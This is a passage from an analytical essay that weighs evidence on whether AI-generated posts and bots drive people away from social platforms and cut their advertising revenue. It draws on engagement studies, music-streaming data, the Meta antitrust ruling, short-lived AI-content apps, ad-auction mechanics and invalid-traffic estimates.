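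Wu and colleagues compared each post with other posts by the same author, which they could do for 559,149 posts by 106,968 people. They also adjusted for the month and the day of the week. Comparing all AI posts with all human ones would be misleading, because a celebrity's posts draw thousands of likes whether or not AI wrote them, and heavy users of AI differ from other people in their countries and favorite topics. Engagement here means reactions plus comments.

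When a post's AI score was 0.1 higher than the author's usual score, it drew 1.5% more engagement, including 1.9% more comments. The effect is statistically significant but small. The median post had 76 reactions and comments, so a 1.5% increase is about one more reaction or comment.

Most of the difference comes from the form of the posts. Wu and colleagues measured how ten features changed with the AI score and how engagement changed with each feature. Multiplying the two shows how much of the 1.5% passes through a feature:

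- **Length.** A 0.1 rise in the score went with 3% more words. A post twice as long as the author's others drew 24% more engagement, which works out at about 0.9% for a post 3% longer. That is 60% of the association.
- **Links.** About 23% of posts contained a link, and these drew 17% less engagement than the author's other posts. A 0.1 rise in the score made a link about 12% less likely, so roughly 20% of such posts would have one. This accounts for another 34%.
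- **Requests.** AI-assisted posts more often asked readers to comment, share or follow, and those requests brought in more reactions. They account for about 5%.

Formatting and a less cheerful tone had small effects in the opposite direction, leaving 92.4% of the association explained. With all ten features held constant, the AI score no longer predicted total engagement, though a small association with comments remained. A person could apparently do as well by writing longer posts, leaving out links and asking for comments, but AI makes such posts quicker to produce.

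The researchers also compared the first and second halves of the posting histories of 44,936 authors who had posted at least four times. The 6,616 authors whose average score rose by at least 0.1 drew 5.6% more engagement per post in the second half and posted 10.7% more often, for about 17% more engagement in total. The 6,314 authors whose average score fell by at least 0.1 drew 6.4% less engagement per post.

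This doesn't prove that AI writing caused the extra engagement, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. People may use AI mainly for posts they care about, such as a product launch or a new job, which would get more engagement anyway. The comparison over time has the same weakness, because someone who decides to build a following may start using AI and make hundreds of new contacts in the same month. The data can't rule this out, since follower counts are missing for 63% of posts. People who cut back on AI also posted 4.5% more often, so at least some of the extra posting by people who started using it may be unrelated to AI.

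The detector is another source of doubt. When Wu and colleagues ran it on LinkedIn posts from before ChatGPT, the average score was 0.39, not far below the 0.50 of the recent posts, and it classified 6.6% of the old posts as AI-generated. A high score on LinkedIn therefore partly reflects a polished corporate style that predates chatbots, and readers may have been responding to that polish. Random errors in the score would make the true association look weaker, while a bias toward polished writing could make it look stronger.

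An experiment could settle the question by having an AI rewrite a random selection of posts from willing authors. Until then, the study is best read as good evidence that LinkedIn's readers did not respond less to AI writing when nobody told them AI was involved. The data has no view counts, so the study can't show how many people saw the posts. It also can't show whether all the accounts that reacted were human, and it ends before LinkedIn began acting against AI posts. Readers often respond differently when told that AI wrote a post, as the next section discusses.

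### Deezer, where the flood gets few listeners

The music service Deezer is a useful comparison because it measures both uploads and streams. Its April report, *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026), gives a figure of almost 75,000 fully AI-generated tracks uploaded a day. By June it was nearly 90,000, more than half of all uploads on peak days, according to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). In both reports, AI tracks drew only 1% to 3% of streams. Deezer gave the same figures in an October post, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*.

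The human audience is even smaller than that share suggests. Deezer found that up to 85% of streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning plays faked to collect royalties, compared with 8% of streams across its whole catalog. If 85% of them are still fraudulent, genuine listening to AI music is between 0.15% and 0.45% of all streams.

Deezer says AI music gets a low share of its streams because the company keeps that music away from listeners, so the low share doesn't necessarily mean that people don't want it. Since 2025, Deezer has left every track it identifies as AI out of its automatic recommendations and its editors' playlists. Listeners would struggle to avoid such tracks by ear. In a survey that Deezer commissioned from Ipsos, 97% of 9,000 people could not tell two AI songs from a human one. The low share of streams shows that a platform can limit the attention AI content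 gets if it can identify that content and chooses not to promote it.

This would be harder to repeat on a social network for two reasons. Deezer says its detector misses about 2 in 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. It can do this because music generators leave traces in the sound, whereas short written posts offer much less to detect. New songs also compete with decades of older recordings that people already love, so even a huge number of uploads is a small part of what there is to play. Social feeds consist mostly of recent posts, so a large number of new ones can reach readers much faster.

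### What it would take for AI posts to dominate

A little algebra shows how supply and attention fit together. Let s be the AI-made share of posts and r the views an average AI post gets, divided by the views of an average human one. Then:

AI share of views = (s × r) ÷ (s × r + 1 − s)

The result is more than half when r is greater than (1 − s) ÷ s. The smaller the supply, the more popular each AI post has to be:

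| AI share of posts | Example | Views an AI post needs, compared with a human post |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Reddit (GPTZero) | 19 times as many |
| 18% | five platforms together (GPTZero) | 4.6 times as many |
| 25% | Facebook (GPTZero) | 3 times as many |
| 42% | LinkedIn (GPTZero) | 1.4 times as many |

The same calculation works for reactions. If the 1.5% found by Wu and colleagues held all the way from a score of 0 to a score of 1, a fully AI-written post would draw about 16% more engagement than a fully human one by the same author. At LinkedIn's 42% share of AI posts, those posts would get about 46% of engagement. They would get more than half once they made up about 46% of posts. On Reddit, the same advantage would give AI posts about 6% of engagement. These estimates are rough because few posts sit at either end of the scale and the association may not be causal.

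AI posts could dominate engagement on LinkedIn with only a modest further rise in their number, as long as they keep drawing at least as many reactions as human posts. On the other platforms, that would require either several times as many AI posts or a minority of them going viral repeatedly. If bots supplied the reactions, AI posts could also dominate recorded engagement without getting much attention from people.

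Platforms have some control over r through how they rank posts, and Deezer has pushed it close to zero. LinkedIn announced in May 2026 that it would detect AI-generated posts and show them to fewer people. But the AI-generated share of the LinkedIn posts that GPTZero's users saw was higher in July than in March, and averaged 42% from July to October. It might have been higher still without the policy. The share across all five platforms has stopped rising since July, which could mean that countermeasures are starting to work, or that most people who want AI to write their posts already use it.

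## Whether people leave when machines fill the feed

Many people say that AI has made what they read and watch worse. Gartner (2026), a business research company, surveyed 307 US consumers in March, and 49% agreed that generative AI had lowered the quality of available content, as did 57% of younger consumers, including Gen Z and millennials. A sample of 307 has a margin of error of nearly six points either way, and the question covered content in general, so people may have had news sites or search results in mind as well as social feeds. In a larger survey from October 2025, reported in an earlier release from Gartner (2026), half of the 1,539 respondents said they would rather buy from brands that keep generative AI out of their advertising and other public messages.

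Step 2 of the claim needs evidence of more than dislike, because people can dislike a feed and keep scrolling. Li and Banks read 516 posts and comments that mentioned "AI slop" on six Reddit forums. Many complained about melted faces, nonsensical plots and the amount of cruelty to cartoon animals. Others were having fun. One commenter listed the recurring characters and joked that the "AI slop cinematic universe" was getting crowded, which suggests they had watched many of the videos. Li and Banks picked forums where people were likely to discuss such videos, so the sample can't show how common either reaction is.

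### What an AI label changes

Label experiments come closer to measuring behavior, because researchers can show people the same post with and without a notice that AI made it. The clearest result is a loss of trust. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a paper on ways to credit AI in social feeds, cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI, whether the disclosure was voluntary or required.

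Findings on engagement are less consistent. *Unspectacular Feed* also cites research in which a label that gave only a post's AI origin had little effect on whether people intended to engage with it. But *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of how platforms apply EU labeling rules, cites two 2026 papers, by Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer and by Carney, Riveros and Tully, that found engagement can fall when content has an AI label. The wording of the labels may explain some of the disagreement. Li and Lu found that readers reacted better to an AI-generated news image when the publisher explained that it protected someone's privacy than when the publisher said it saved money. Even with the privacy explanation, readers trusted the publisher less than if it had used a photograph.

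Stanusch and colleagues compared real engagement figures for labeled and unlabeled AI videos that they found through TikTok searches in June 2025, and the difference was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that labels don't matter. Each of the two rounds included fewer than 100 labeled items, and some TikTok videos get thousands of times more views than others, so only a very large effect would have stood out. Creators also chose to add nearly all of the labels, so labeled and unlabeled videos may have differed in other ways. Labels add little when a video is obviously AI-generated, such as one showing a politician as a toddler.

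Labels can only change the behavior of people who see them, and about half of TikTok's AI items had none. Labeling only some AI posts may even mislead people. Some research cited in *Drowning in AI Slop* found that it made them more likely to believe misleading AI posts without a label.

### Time spent on social media

At first glance, surveys of time use support the prediction in step 2. Time on social media peaked in 2022 and has declined steadily since, according to an analysis of 250,000 adults in more than 50 countries that GWI, an audience research company, did for the Financial Times (Irish Times, 2025). People spent an average of two hours and 20 minutes a day on social media, nearly 10% less than in 2022, according to MediaCat's *Social media consumption ‘peaked in 2022’*. The decline was clearest among 16- to 24-year-olds, although they still spent more than two and a half hours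 a day (FlowingData, 2025). Younger people were also the most likely to tell Gartner that AI had made content worse.

AI-made posts probably didn't start the decline, though they may have added to it later. At the start of 2023, time on social media was at a record high, according to DataReportal's *Digital 2023 Deep-Dive*, which used GWI's data. By June, GWI's *Time spent online declines for just the second time* (2023) was reporting a global fall. ChatGPT had then been public for about seven months, and AI video was still a curiosity.

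Regional differences are a second problem for the idea that AI-made posts drive people away. Time on social media fell fastest in Asia-Pacific, more modestly in Europe, and not at all in North America, according to the7stars' *Has Social Media Usage Really Peaked?*. It was still rising in the United States, where Gartner found so much dissatisfaction. There is no obvious reason why Americans would have seen fewer AI-made posts than Europeans.

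The GWI analysis can't settle whether people leave, because it relies on self-reported habits and came out in October 2025, too early to capture any reaction to the rise in AI-written posts in 2026.

### Why friends' posts gave way to strangers' videos

Friends' posts also take up a smaller share of the time people spend on Meta's apps, which can look like machines displacing people. In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) went to trial to prove that Meta held an illegal monopoly. Meta argued that it competes with TikTok and YouTube because its apps are no longer mainly for keeping up with friends. One of its slides showed that the share had fallen since 2023 from 22% to 17% on Facebook and from 11% to 7% on Instagram, according to The Keyword's *Zuckerberg*.

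Judge James Boasberg wrote in his *Memorandum Opinion* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025) that friends' content made up 17% of Americans' time on Facebook and 7% on Instagram in January 2025. Over two years, the share had fallen by "almost a quarter" on Facebook and "more than a third" on Instagram. These declines match the slide's figures, which fell from 22% to 17% on Facebook (a 23% drop) and from 11% to 7% on Instagram (a 36% drop).

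Reels, short videos made mostly by strangers, replaced friends' posts. Over the same two years, the share of time spent on Reels more than doubled on Facebook and more than tripled on Instagram. The ruling often calls such videos "AI-recommended", meaning that a machine-learning system chose them for the viewer, though a person may well have filmed them.

Boasberg gave six causes for the change:

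- Smartphones spread from 35% of Americans in 2011 to 91% in 2024, and group chats became an easier way to keep up with friends.
- Mobile data became fast and cheap enough for video.
- Recommendation systems got much better at finding videos that a particular person would like.
- Friend lists went stale, filling up with people whom users no longer knew well.
- TikTok arrived in the United States in 2018, and Meta copied it with Reels, on Instagram in 2020 and Facebook in 2021.
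- Posting in public went out of fashion.

None of the six is AI-made content, and all were under way before ChatGPT's release. Most personal sharing now happens in private. Meta said at the trial that people send 63 times as many messages in its apps each day as they make public posts, according to Social Media Today.

The ruling describes two experiments directly relevant to step 2. Facebook showed some users 20% more friends' content in their feeds and others 20% less. Time on Facebook was virtually unchanged in both groups. Instagram gave most users Reels but withheld it from a control group. Users with Reels spent 48% more time in the app, opened it over 10% more often and were about 5% less likely to stop using it.

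The Reels result also shows that friends' posts can fall as a share of time on Instagram without anyone seeing fewer of them. If someone who spends 11 of every 100 minutes on friends' posts adds 48 minutes of Reels, that share drops from 11% to 7.4% (11 of 148 minutes). People probably both added time on Reels and saw fewer friends' posts, since Meta's internal documents also describe a shrinking supply of those posts.

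People evidently keep watching videos posted by people they don't know. They may also keep watching videos that no person made, but neither experiment tested that. Meta could test it the same way, by withholding AI-made posts from a control group and comparing how long each group stays, and the result would be better evidence than any of the surveys.

The ruling also gives reason to be cautious about surveys. Users told Meta that they wanted more posts from friends, but the time they spent on Facebook didn't change when they got them. Curtis Cobb, Meta's vice president of research, testified that ratings of the company mostly follow the news about it. An internal study found no significant and consistent effect of those ratings on how often people posted, commented or clicked "like".

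Most of this evidence came from Meta's own defense. The FTC argued instead that unhappy users stayed because they had nowhere else to go. Boasberg rejected this, saying that users had several alternatives and were turning to them "in droves". The case is now on appeal, and Meta filed its brief in August, according to Shopifreaks' *Meta tells the appeals court the FTC’s monopoly case fails* (2026). If the FTC is right, people might put up with a feed full of AI posts only until they have a good alternative. But if they can already leave, as Boasberg concluded, their staying is evidence that they find the feed worth their time.

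### Four services that machines filled

Machines have supplied much more of the content on four other services than on Facebook or Instagram. Three were designed to have machines supply nearly everything, and bots overran the fourth.

Moltbook opened in January 2026 as a Reddit-like site for AI agents. The agents posted, commented and voted while the people who had created them watched, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). People came to watch AI systems gossip with each other. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) counted more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents.

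*Form Without Function* (2026) tracked 53,809 of those agents that had been active enough to study, and 92.7% of them had stopped before the end of a 40-day window. The largest group was last seen on February 1 and 2, during a spike in the site's activity. An agent usually goes quiet because its owner has switched it off, lost interest or stopped paying for it. The dropout rate is therefore a rough measure of how quickly owners tired of the site, but it doesn't measure how long other people kept coming to read.

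By the spring, Moltbook had less worth reading. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026), which covers 78 days, found that 64.1% of posts were about cryptocurrency and that 50,926 had signs of pump-and-dump schemes, in which promoters talk up an asset and then sell it. Some of the "agents" were people. Security flaws let humans pose as agents and publish fake posts, according to Founded, so nobody can be sure how much of the activity was automated.

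Meta bought Moltbook on March 10, and the site kept running with no visible change in posting. Meta hired the founders into its AI division and told AP (2026) that the deal would open "new ways for AI agents to work for people and businesses", so the purchase isn't good evidence that bot conversation has an audience.

**Digg** is the only one of the four where people came to interact with each other. Members joined communities, posted links and comments, and voted up what they liked, according to Daily Dot. The open beta ran from January 14 to March 14, TechSpot reported. Besides the search spammers mentioned earlier, Digg faced AI accounts that interfered with its voting, and a site that ranks links by its members' votes has little to offer if those votes are fake. Chowdhry's *Digg* reports that the company banned tens of thousands of accounts and brought in outside vendors, but the bots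 kept coming. Justin Mezzell, the chief executive, wrote that the company could no longer trust that votes and comments were real.

But bots were only one reason Digg closed. Reuters' *Digg cuts jobs after facing AI bot surge* (2026) reports that Mezzell also said Digg had failed to find product-market fit, meaning a product that enough people want. In a notice quoted in disassociated's *AI spam, the latter day internet, force digg.com offline for now* (2026), the company blamed the pull of established sites: "Network effects aren't just a moat, they're a wall." A struggling site might have closed even without the bot attack, which a thriving one might have survived.

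Digg came back in May as a very different site that collects news about AI by following 1,000 people in research, investing and media, chosen from their connections on X, according to Engadget's *Digg is back again, this time to aggregate AI news*. Because Digg chooses these people in advance, it doesn't have to check whether each new voter is human.

**Sora**, OpenAI's app for making and sharing short AI videos, opened in September 2025. People who downloaded it knew they would be watching AI video. It reached the top of the US App Store and passed a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had. Monthly downloads peaked at 3.2 million in November, then fell to 2.2 million in December and 1.2 million in January, according to market research figures in Neowin's *OpenAI's Sora app loses its steam*.

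Downloads count new arrivals, so they can fall while existing users stay. Bloomberg's *The AI Video Apps Gaining Ground After OpenAI’s Sora Shutdown* (2026) reported that Sora still had 4.7 million monthly users in March 2026. That is a little under half of its roughly 10.7 million downloads through February. The comparison is crude, because the estimates come from different firms and some people may have opened the app only to save their videos after OpenAI announced on March 24 that it was closing Sora. Even so, a large minority of the people who tried Sora were probably still opening it months later.

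The closure is weak evidence of what viewers wanted. Sora used a lot of computing power, which was scarce, and Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) described it as unprofitable and a natural target for cuts ahead of a possible stock market listing. In-app purchases had brought in only about $2.1 million, according to ContentGrip's *OpenAI shuts down Sora app after six months*. OpenAI shut down the app and website on April 26. An owner with cheaper computing, or with advertisements to sell, might have kept them running.

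Meta launched Vibes, a feed of AI videos in its Meta AI app, in September 2025. *Meta AI's app downloads and daily users spiked after launch of 'Vibes'* (Perez, 2025) reports that the app's daily users rose from about 775,000 to 2.7 million in four weeks. Vibes may not account for all of that growth, because people also use the app as a chatbot and Sora's launch in the same weeks was drawing attention to AI video. Even if it does, 2.7 million is tiny beside the more than 3 billion people who use Facebook.

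Meta later reported that people had made three times as much content in the Meta AI app in the last quarter of 2025 as a year before. Social Media Today's *Do you want to scroll through an endless feed* noted that this was a little misleading, since the Vibes feed did not exist a year before. eWeek's *Meta Tests Standalone 'Vibes' App to Compete With OpenAI’s Sora* reported that Meta has not shared exact usage figures for Vibes. Meta tested the feed as a separate app in February, and the app was still listed in July, which is evidence of Meta's interest but only indirect evidence of viewers' interest.

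### Feeds for watching and feeds for dealing with people

The claim is about established platforms that slowly fill with machines, and none of the four services was one. They do suggest that whether people leave depends on what they come for.

Someone watching videos to pass the time gets most of the benefit from the video itself, whoever or whatever made it. TikTok and Reels also rank AI videos against everything else they could show, so viewers see mainly the ones that hold people's attention. Sora and Vibes had no human-made videos to offer when the novelty wore off. AI content therefore seems more likely to survive as part of an entertainment feed than as the whole of it, and people may stay on platforms that mix it with human-made videos.

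Conversation and advice are different because their value depends on coming from a person. A stranger's account of recovering from an operation is useful because it happened to them. An upvote matters because a reader thought the post was good. A recruiter might care about a thoughtful LinkedIn post because it is partly a sample of its author's thinking. A machine-written post can be equally good and still lack what readers came for. This fits Schilke and Reimann's finding that people who disclose using AI lose trust, though it is less clear that their posts lose engagement.

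People can only react to machines they notice, though. Members of r/changemyview argued for months with accounts posting AI-written comments without publicly suggesting that AI might be involved. Wu and colleagues found that LinkedIn readers gave AI-written posts at least as many reactions as human ones. A platform might therefore keep its members while bots multiply, then lose many of them quickly once they learn about the bots. It could also lose few, since a person who needs LinkedIn to find a job can distrust the posts and still keep the account.

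Many of the largest platforms serve both purposes, but in different parts of the app. On Instagram, people watch strangers in the public feed and talk to their friends in messages, where it is much harder for an unknown bot to join in. People could keep coming back to talk to their friends even if the feed filled with AI videos. Reddit and LinkedIn have less protection because people there talk to each other in public posts.

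## What advertisers pay for and how bots affect it

Even if people keep scrolling through a feed full of AI-made posts, advertisers could pay less if they thought many of the viewers were machines. How much less they would pay depends on what they are buying. Facebook and Instagram auction advertising space one showing at a time rather than selling it at a fixed price.

### How the auction works

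Meta holds an instant auction when someone opens Facebook or Instagram, which adds up to billions of auctions a day, according to The Keyword's *Meta uses automated auctions to deliver ads on Facebook and Instagram*. It works roughly like this:

1. An advertiser chooses an audience and a goal, such as a click, an app installation or a sale, and bids an amount for each one.
2. When a person opens the app, software picks out the ads aimed at people like them.
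3. For each ad, a model estimates how likely this person is to do what the advertiser wants.
4. The software multiplies the bid by that probability and adds a score for the ad's quality.
5. The ad with the highest total appears in the feed.

Graphed's *What is Facebook Ad Bidding?*, a guide from a software vendor, gives the formula:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

The quality score draws partly on whether people hide the ad, according to Marin Software, another vendor.

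Multiplying by the probability lets advertisers with different goals compete for the same space. Suppose a shoe shop bids $20 for a sale and the person seeing the ad has a 0.1% chance of buying. Its bid is worth 2 cents for this showing. A game company bids $1 for a click, and the person has a 1.5% chance of clicking, so its bid is worth 1.5 cents. The shoe shop is ahead, but if its quality score adds 0.2 cents and the game's adds 1 cent, the game wins, 2.5 cents to 2.2 cents.

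Prices per impression, per click and per sale are convertible in the same way. If 1% of people click on an ad, $10 for a thousand impressions buys 10 clicks at $1 each. If one in 50 of the people who click makes a purchase, each sale costs $50. An advertiser who could predict these rates perfectly would not care which of the three it paid for, as long as all the viewers were human. Bots break the equivalence:

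| The advertiser pays for | Price | Cost of a bot that only loads the ad | Cost of a bot that also clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impressions | $10 per thousand | 1 cent | 1 cent |
| Clicks | $1 each | Nothing | $1 |
| Sales | $50 each | Nothing | Nothing, unless it fakes a sale |

Meta can bill advertisers for something other than what they bid on. Its *Bidding overview*, a guide for developers, gives different settings for an app company that wants to spend about $10 on 1,000 daily views and one that wants to spend $10 on each installation. Meta bills both for impressions, but it shows the second company's ads to people who are more likely to install the app.

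If bots never install anything, a model that learns from results should estimate their chance of installing an app as close to zero. Advertisers seeking installations would then rarely win auctions to show them ads, even if nobody had identified the accounts as bots. Bots should therefore do less harm to platforms that sell results than to platforms that sell views, as long as the bots can't fake the results.

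### What happens to revenue when bots arrive

Suppose a platform shows 800,000 ads to people in a day, and advertisers value these at $10 per thousand. Without bots, it earns $8,000. Now suppose bots arrive and load another 200,000 ads, so that they account for 20% of a million impressions. What the platform earns depends on what advertisers believe:

| Situation | Impressions | Price per thousand | Revenue |
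|---|---|---|---|
| No bots | 800,000 | $10 | $8,000 |
| 20% bots, and advertisers know it | 1,000,000 | $8 | $8,000 |
| 20% bots, and advertisers notice none | 1,000,000 | $10 | $10,000 |
| 20% bots, and advertisers fear 60% | 1,000,000 | $4 | $4,000 |
| 60% bots, and advertisers know it | 2,000,000 | $4 | $8,000 |

Advertisers who know about the bots pay a fifth less per impression for a quarter more impressions, and the two changes cancel out. If they notice nothing, they overpay by $2,000. If they fear that 60% of the viewers are bots, they pay only half of what the human audience is worth to them. In general:

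revenue = value of the human impressions × (1 − bot share advertisers believe) ÷ (1 − true bot share)

When advertisers estimate the bot share correctly, the fraction equals 1 and the bot share drops out. The platform's income then depends on how many people see its ads and how much those people are worth to advertisers, so it could be 60% bots without losing income. Bots reduce income in this model only if they drive people away or make advertisers distrust the count.

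Removing bots helps a platform's revenue only if advertisers believe the bots are gone. A platform that deletes every bot while its advertisers still assume 20% of impressions come from bots will sell 800,000 impressions at $8 per thousand and earn $6,400, which is less than it earned with the bots. A platform whose bots have gone unnoticed will lose $2,000 a day by disclosing them, and could lose $6,000 a day if the news leads advertisers to overestimate how many there are.

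Advertisers can therefore pay less per impression, which is step 3 of the claim, without the platform's revenue falling. Revenue could fall if people left the platform. If a quarter of the human audience left, the remaining 600,000 impressions would bring in $6,000 at the same price, though the price might rise because advertisers would be competing for fewer spaces.

### What the example leaves out

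False clicks can cost advertisers more than the price of the clicks because advertising systems learn from them. Suppose a system tries an ad on two audiences, with 1,000 impressions each. Audience A produces 10 clicks, all by people. Audience B produces 5 clicks by people and 10 by bots, so it looks better and the system moves the whole budget there. The advertiser now gets half as many human clicks for its money as it would from A. Nick Morley, chief executive of Lunio, which sells protection against false clicks, has given the same warning about the data that bidding systems train on, according to PPC Land (2026). If the resulting poor targeting lowers the value of a thousand human impressions from $10 to $9 in the earlier example, revenue falls to $7,200 even when advertisers know exactly how many bots there are.

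Bots can also fake the results that advertisers pay for, such as app installs and requests for quotes. Purchases are harder to fake because someone has to pay, although a fraudster with a stolen card can place an order that the shop must later refund. Each fake result also trains the ad-targeting model to show ads to similar accounts, which undoes the protection that advertisers would otherwise get from paying only for results.

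The platform pays for the computing and bandwidth that bots use. If serving a thousand impressions cost 50 cents, a platform with no bots would spend $400 of its $8,000 revenue and keep $7,600. At 60% bots, it would spend $1,000 and keep $7,000 of the same revenue.

Finally, many bots never load an ad. Bots that post through a platform's programming interface don't need to open the feed, and a crawler may take only a page's text. These bots add nothing to the million impressions, so Meta's estimate that fewer than 5% of its daily users have only violating accounts doesn't mean that bots load 5% of its ads. A spam bot that loads no ads can still reduce revenue if its posts make people stop using the platform.

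### Meta's revenue in 2026

Meta's advertising income has not fallen, even though GPTZero classified a quarter of the Facebook posts its users saw as AI-generated. Advertising supplies about 98% of Meta's revenue. Meta (2026) reported 33% growth in advertising revenue for the first quarter, and the company reported 27% for the second. The third-quarter figures below come from Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth as Free Cash Flow Swings to a Deficit* (2026).

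| Quarter of 2026 | Advertising revenue | Change in revenue | Change in impressions | Change in price per ad | Daily users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $55.02 billion | +33% | +19% | +12% | 3.56 billion |
| Second | $59.36 billion | +27% | +14% | +12% | 3.60 billion |
| Third | $63.06 billion | +26% | +10% | +14% | 3.64 billion |

Changes are measured against the same quarter of 2025. Over the nine months, Meta took in $177.4 billion from advertising, 29% more than a year earlier. Exchange rates added slightly to growth, which at constant rates was 29% in the first quarter and 26% in the second.

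Meta's ad prices and impressions rose together, which suggests that advertisers wanted more of its ads. If unnoticed bots had inflated the number of impressions, advertisers who track their sales should have gotten less from each ad and bid less. In the third quarter, impressions rose 10% while daily users rose 3%, so the average user saw about 7% more ads. People may have spent more time in the apps, or Meta may have shown them more ads per minute or put ads in new places, such as WhatsApp's Status feature.

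This evidence doesn't rule out that bots are hurting Meta, because gains from better ad targeting could hide the damage. Mark Zuckerberg said in July that AI was "accelerating our core business". If false clicks and distrust had newly reduced Meta's third-quarter advertising revenue by 5%, that revenue would otherwise have been $66.4 billion, and growth about 33%. Meta would have lost $3.3 billion and still reported 26% growth. Only an experiment could separate the two effects, for example by comparing advertisers' sales in markets where Meta had removed more or fewer bots.

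The user figures are similarly uncertain. Meta's daily users rose by about 100 million in a year. Its own ceiling for violating accounts is 5% of 3.64 billion users, or 182 million, so these accounts could make up the whole increase, although there is no evidence that they do.

Meta's operating income was 37% lower in the third quarter than a year earlier, largely because of a $9.89 billion charge for settling claims over social media and teenagers' mental health. Without the charge, it would have risen about 11%. Nothing in Meta's financial results suggests that bots caused the drop.

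Smaller platforms may be less well protected. Meta can use billions of clicks and sales to learn which accounts are worth showing ads to. A new site that sells plain impressions has little evidence to offer a suspicious advertiser beyond its own count.

### Invalid traffic on the open web

The advertising industry uses the term "invalid traffic" for views and clicks that advertisers should not pay for. The Media Rating Council, which accredits companies that measure advertising, sets the standard and separates invalid traffic into two kinds. General invalid traffic is what routine checks can find, such as crawlers on a published list or visits from known data centers. Sophisticated invalid traffic takes more work to find and includes bots that imitate people. Google's definition of invalid traffic also covers accidental clicks by real users.

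Several companies publish estimates, mostly for ordinary websites and apps. PPC Land reported results from DoubleVerify, which checks where ads appear and who sees them. Spider Labs' *Spider AF Report Reveals $25.3B Global First Half Ad Fraud Losses* (2026) covers the first half of this year. iBusiness' German report *Jeder fünfte Websitebesuch ungültig* ("Every fifth website visit invalid") includes a figure from the detection company Fraud0.

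| Company | Share | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| DoubleVerify | 0.6% | Ads in campaigns that used its protection, 2025 |
| DoubleVerify | 2.8% | Ads in campaigns without it, 2025 |
| Spider Labs | 5.58% | Advertising, first half of 2026 |
| DoubleVerify | 15% | Clicks in the unprotected campaigns it studied, AI bots only |
| Fraud0 | About 21% | Visits to websites |

The shares differ by a factor of 35, partly because each company counted something different. A crawler that visits a site may load no ads, so a fifth of visits can be invalid while the share of invalid ad views is much lower. People click on very few ads, so a small number of bots that click on everything can produce a large share of clicks. DoubleVerify notes that not all the bots behind its 15% were committing fraud.

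All three companies sell detection, so high figures help their sales. DoubleVerify also benefits from comparing protected campaigns with unprotected ones, but this isn't a fair test of its product because advertisers who pay for protection probably also choose better sites. Spider Labs' estimate of $25.3 billion in losses at a rate of 5.58% implies total spending of about $450 billion in six months, so the company appears to have applied the rate it measured to all online advertising worldwide.

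DoubleVerify has less reason to exaggerate a decline. The rate of fraud it measured fell 41% in North America in 2025 and 45% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. This is surprising, since AI agents were spreading quickly. Its filters may have improved, or the bots may have become better at passing as people.

*On pre-bid bot detection and filtration*, a study by Adalytics, a research firm that audits campaigns for advertisers, found that bots could avoid detection without much disguise. The study used more than seven years of records, covering more than two million websites, from three crawlers that visit sites for harmless purposes such as archiving pages. Ads for thousands of brands had loaded for these bots, including some that announced themselves as bots and ran from known data centers. In the study's sample, a tool from Integral Ad Science, a competitor of DoubleVerify, had labeled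 as human 17% of visits by openly declared bots and 77% of visits by bots that didn't declare themselves.

Those error rates make low estimates of fraud harder to trust. If DoubleVerify's tools missed 77% of bots, which nobody has shown, a measured rate of 0.6% would mean a true rate of about 2.6%. DoubleVerify and Adalytics ended up in litigation after Adalytics alleged that DoubleVerify's service also regularly missed bots. Adalytics has its own interest, since advertisers hire it to find this kind of waste. Advertisers also don't always pay for ads that load for bots, because sellers can remove invalid views before billing. However, Adalytics found invoices and log files suggesting that some advertisers had paid.

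Google has begun showing advertisers how much money its filtering of invalid traffic has saved them, including automatic credits (Adegbola, 2026, *Google Ads launches Invalid Traffic Overview Card*). This could raise revenue in the way the worked example suggests, by bringing advertisers' fears about bots closer to the actual level of invalid traffic. But the figures come from Google itself and cover only the traffic it caught.

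The open-web percentages are a poor guide to Facebook or TikTok. A website's owner earns money from each ad on its pages, so they can profit by buying bot visits. The owner of a bot on Facebook usually earns nothing from the ads Meta shows it. Meta also sees how an account behaves over months, while a company checking a single visit to a news site sees very little.

On the open web, advertisers have also started to avoid AI-made content, whether its readers are people or bots. In March 2026, DoubleVerify described a network of more than 200 sites that used language models to write clickbait for about $2.25 an article and collected tens of millions of ad impressions. DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science both sell tools that keep ads off such pages. This is closer to what the four-step claim predicts, because advertisers are withholding money from content for being AI-made. DoubleVerify counted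 more than 500 million impressions that it blocked or monitored for this reason in the first half of 2026 across North America, Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Because that total includes ads it only monitored, it doesn't show how much money moved elsewhere.

### Scam advertisements and the incentive to clean up

In the worked example, a platform earns an extra $2,000 a day from bots that advertisers don't notice, which gives it a reason not to look hard for them. Meta's handling of scam advertisements shows how a company can behave under a similar incentive, although in that case advertisers were cheating users.

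A November 2025 Reuters investigation, reprinted in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, drew on internal Meta documents. Late in 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of its revenue that year, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Its staff estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, which brought in about $7 billion a year.

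Meta banned advertisers only if its software rated them at least 95% likely to be committing fraud. It charged suspected advertisers below that threshold more to win an auction, which staff called "penalty bids". In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion, but the scam ads with the highest legal risk were earning it $3.5 billion every six months.

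Meta disputes much of this. Andy Stone, a spokesman, called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive", saying it counted many legitimate ads, but declined to give a corrected figure. He said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, and that users' reports of scam ads had fallen 58% in 18 months. He also said tests of the penalty bids reduced scam reports and slightly reduced advertising revenue.

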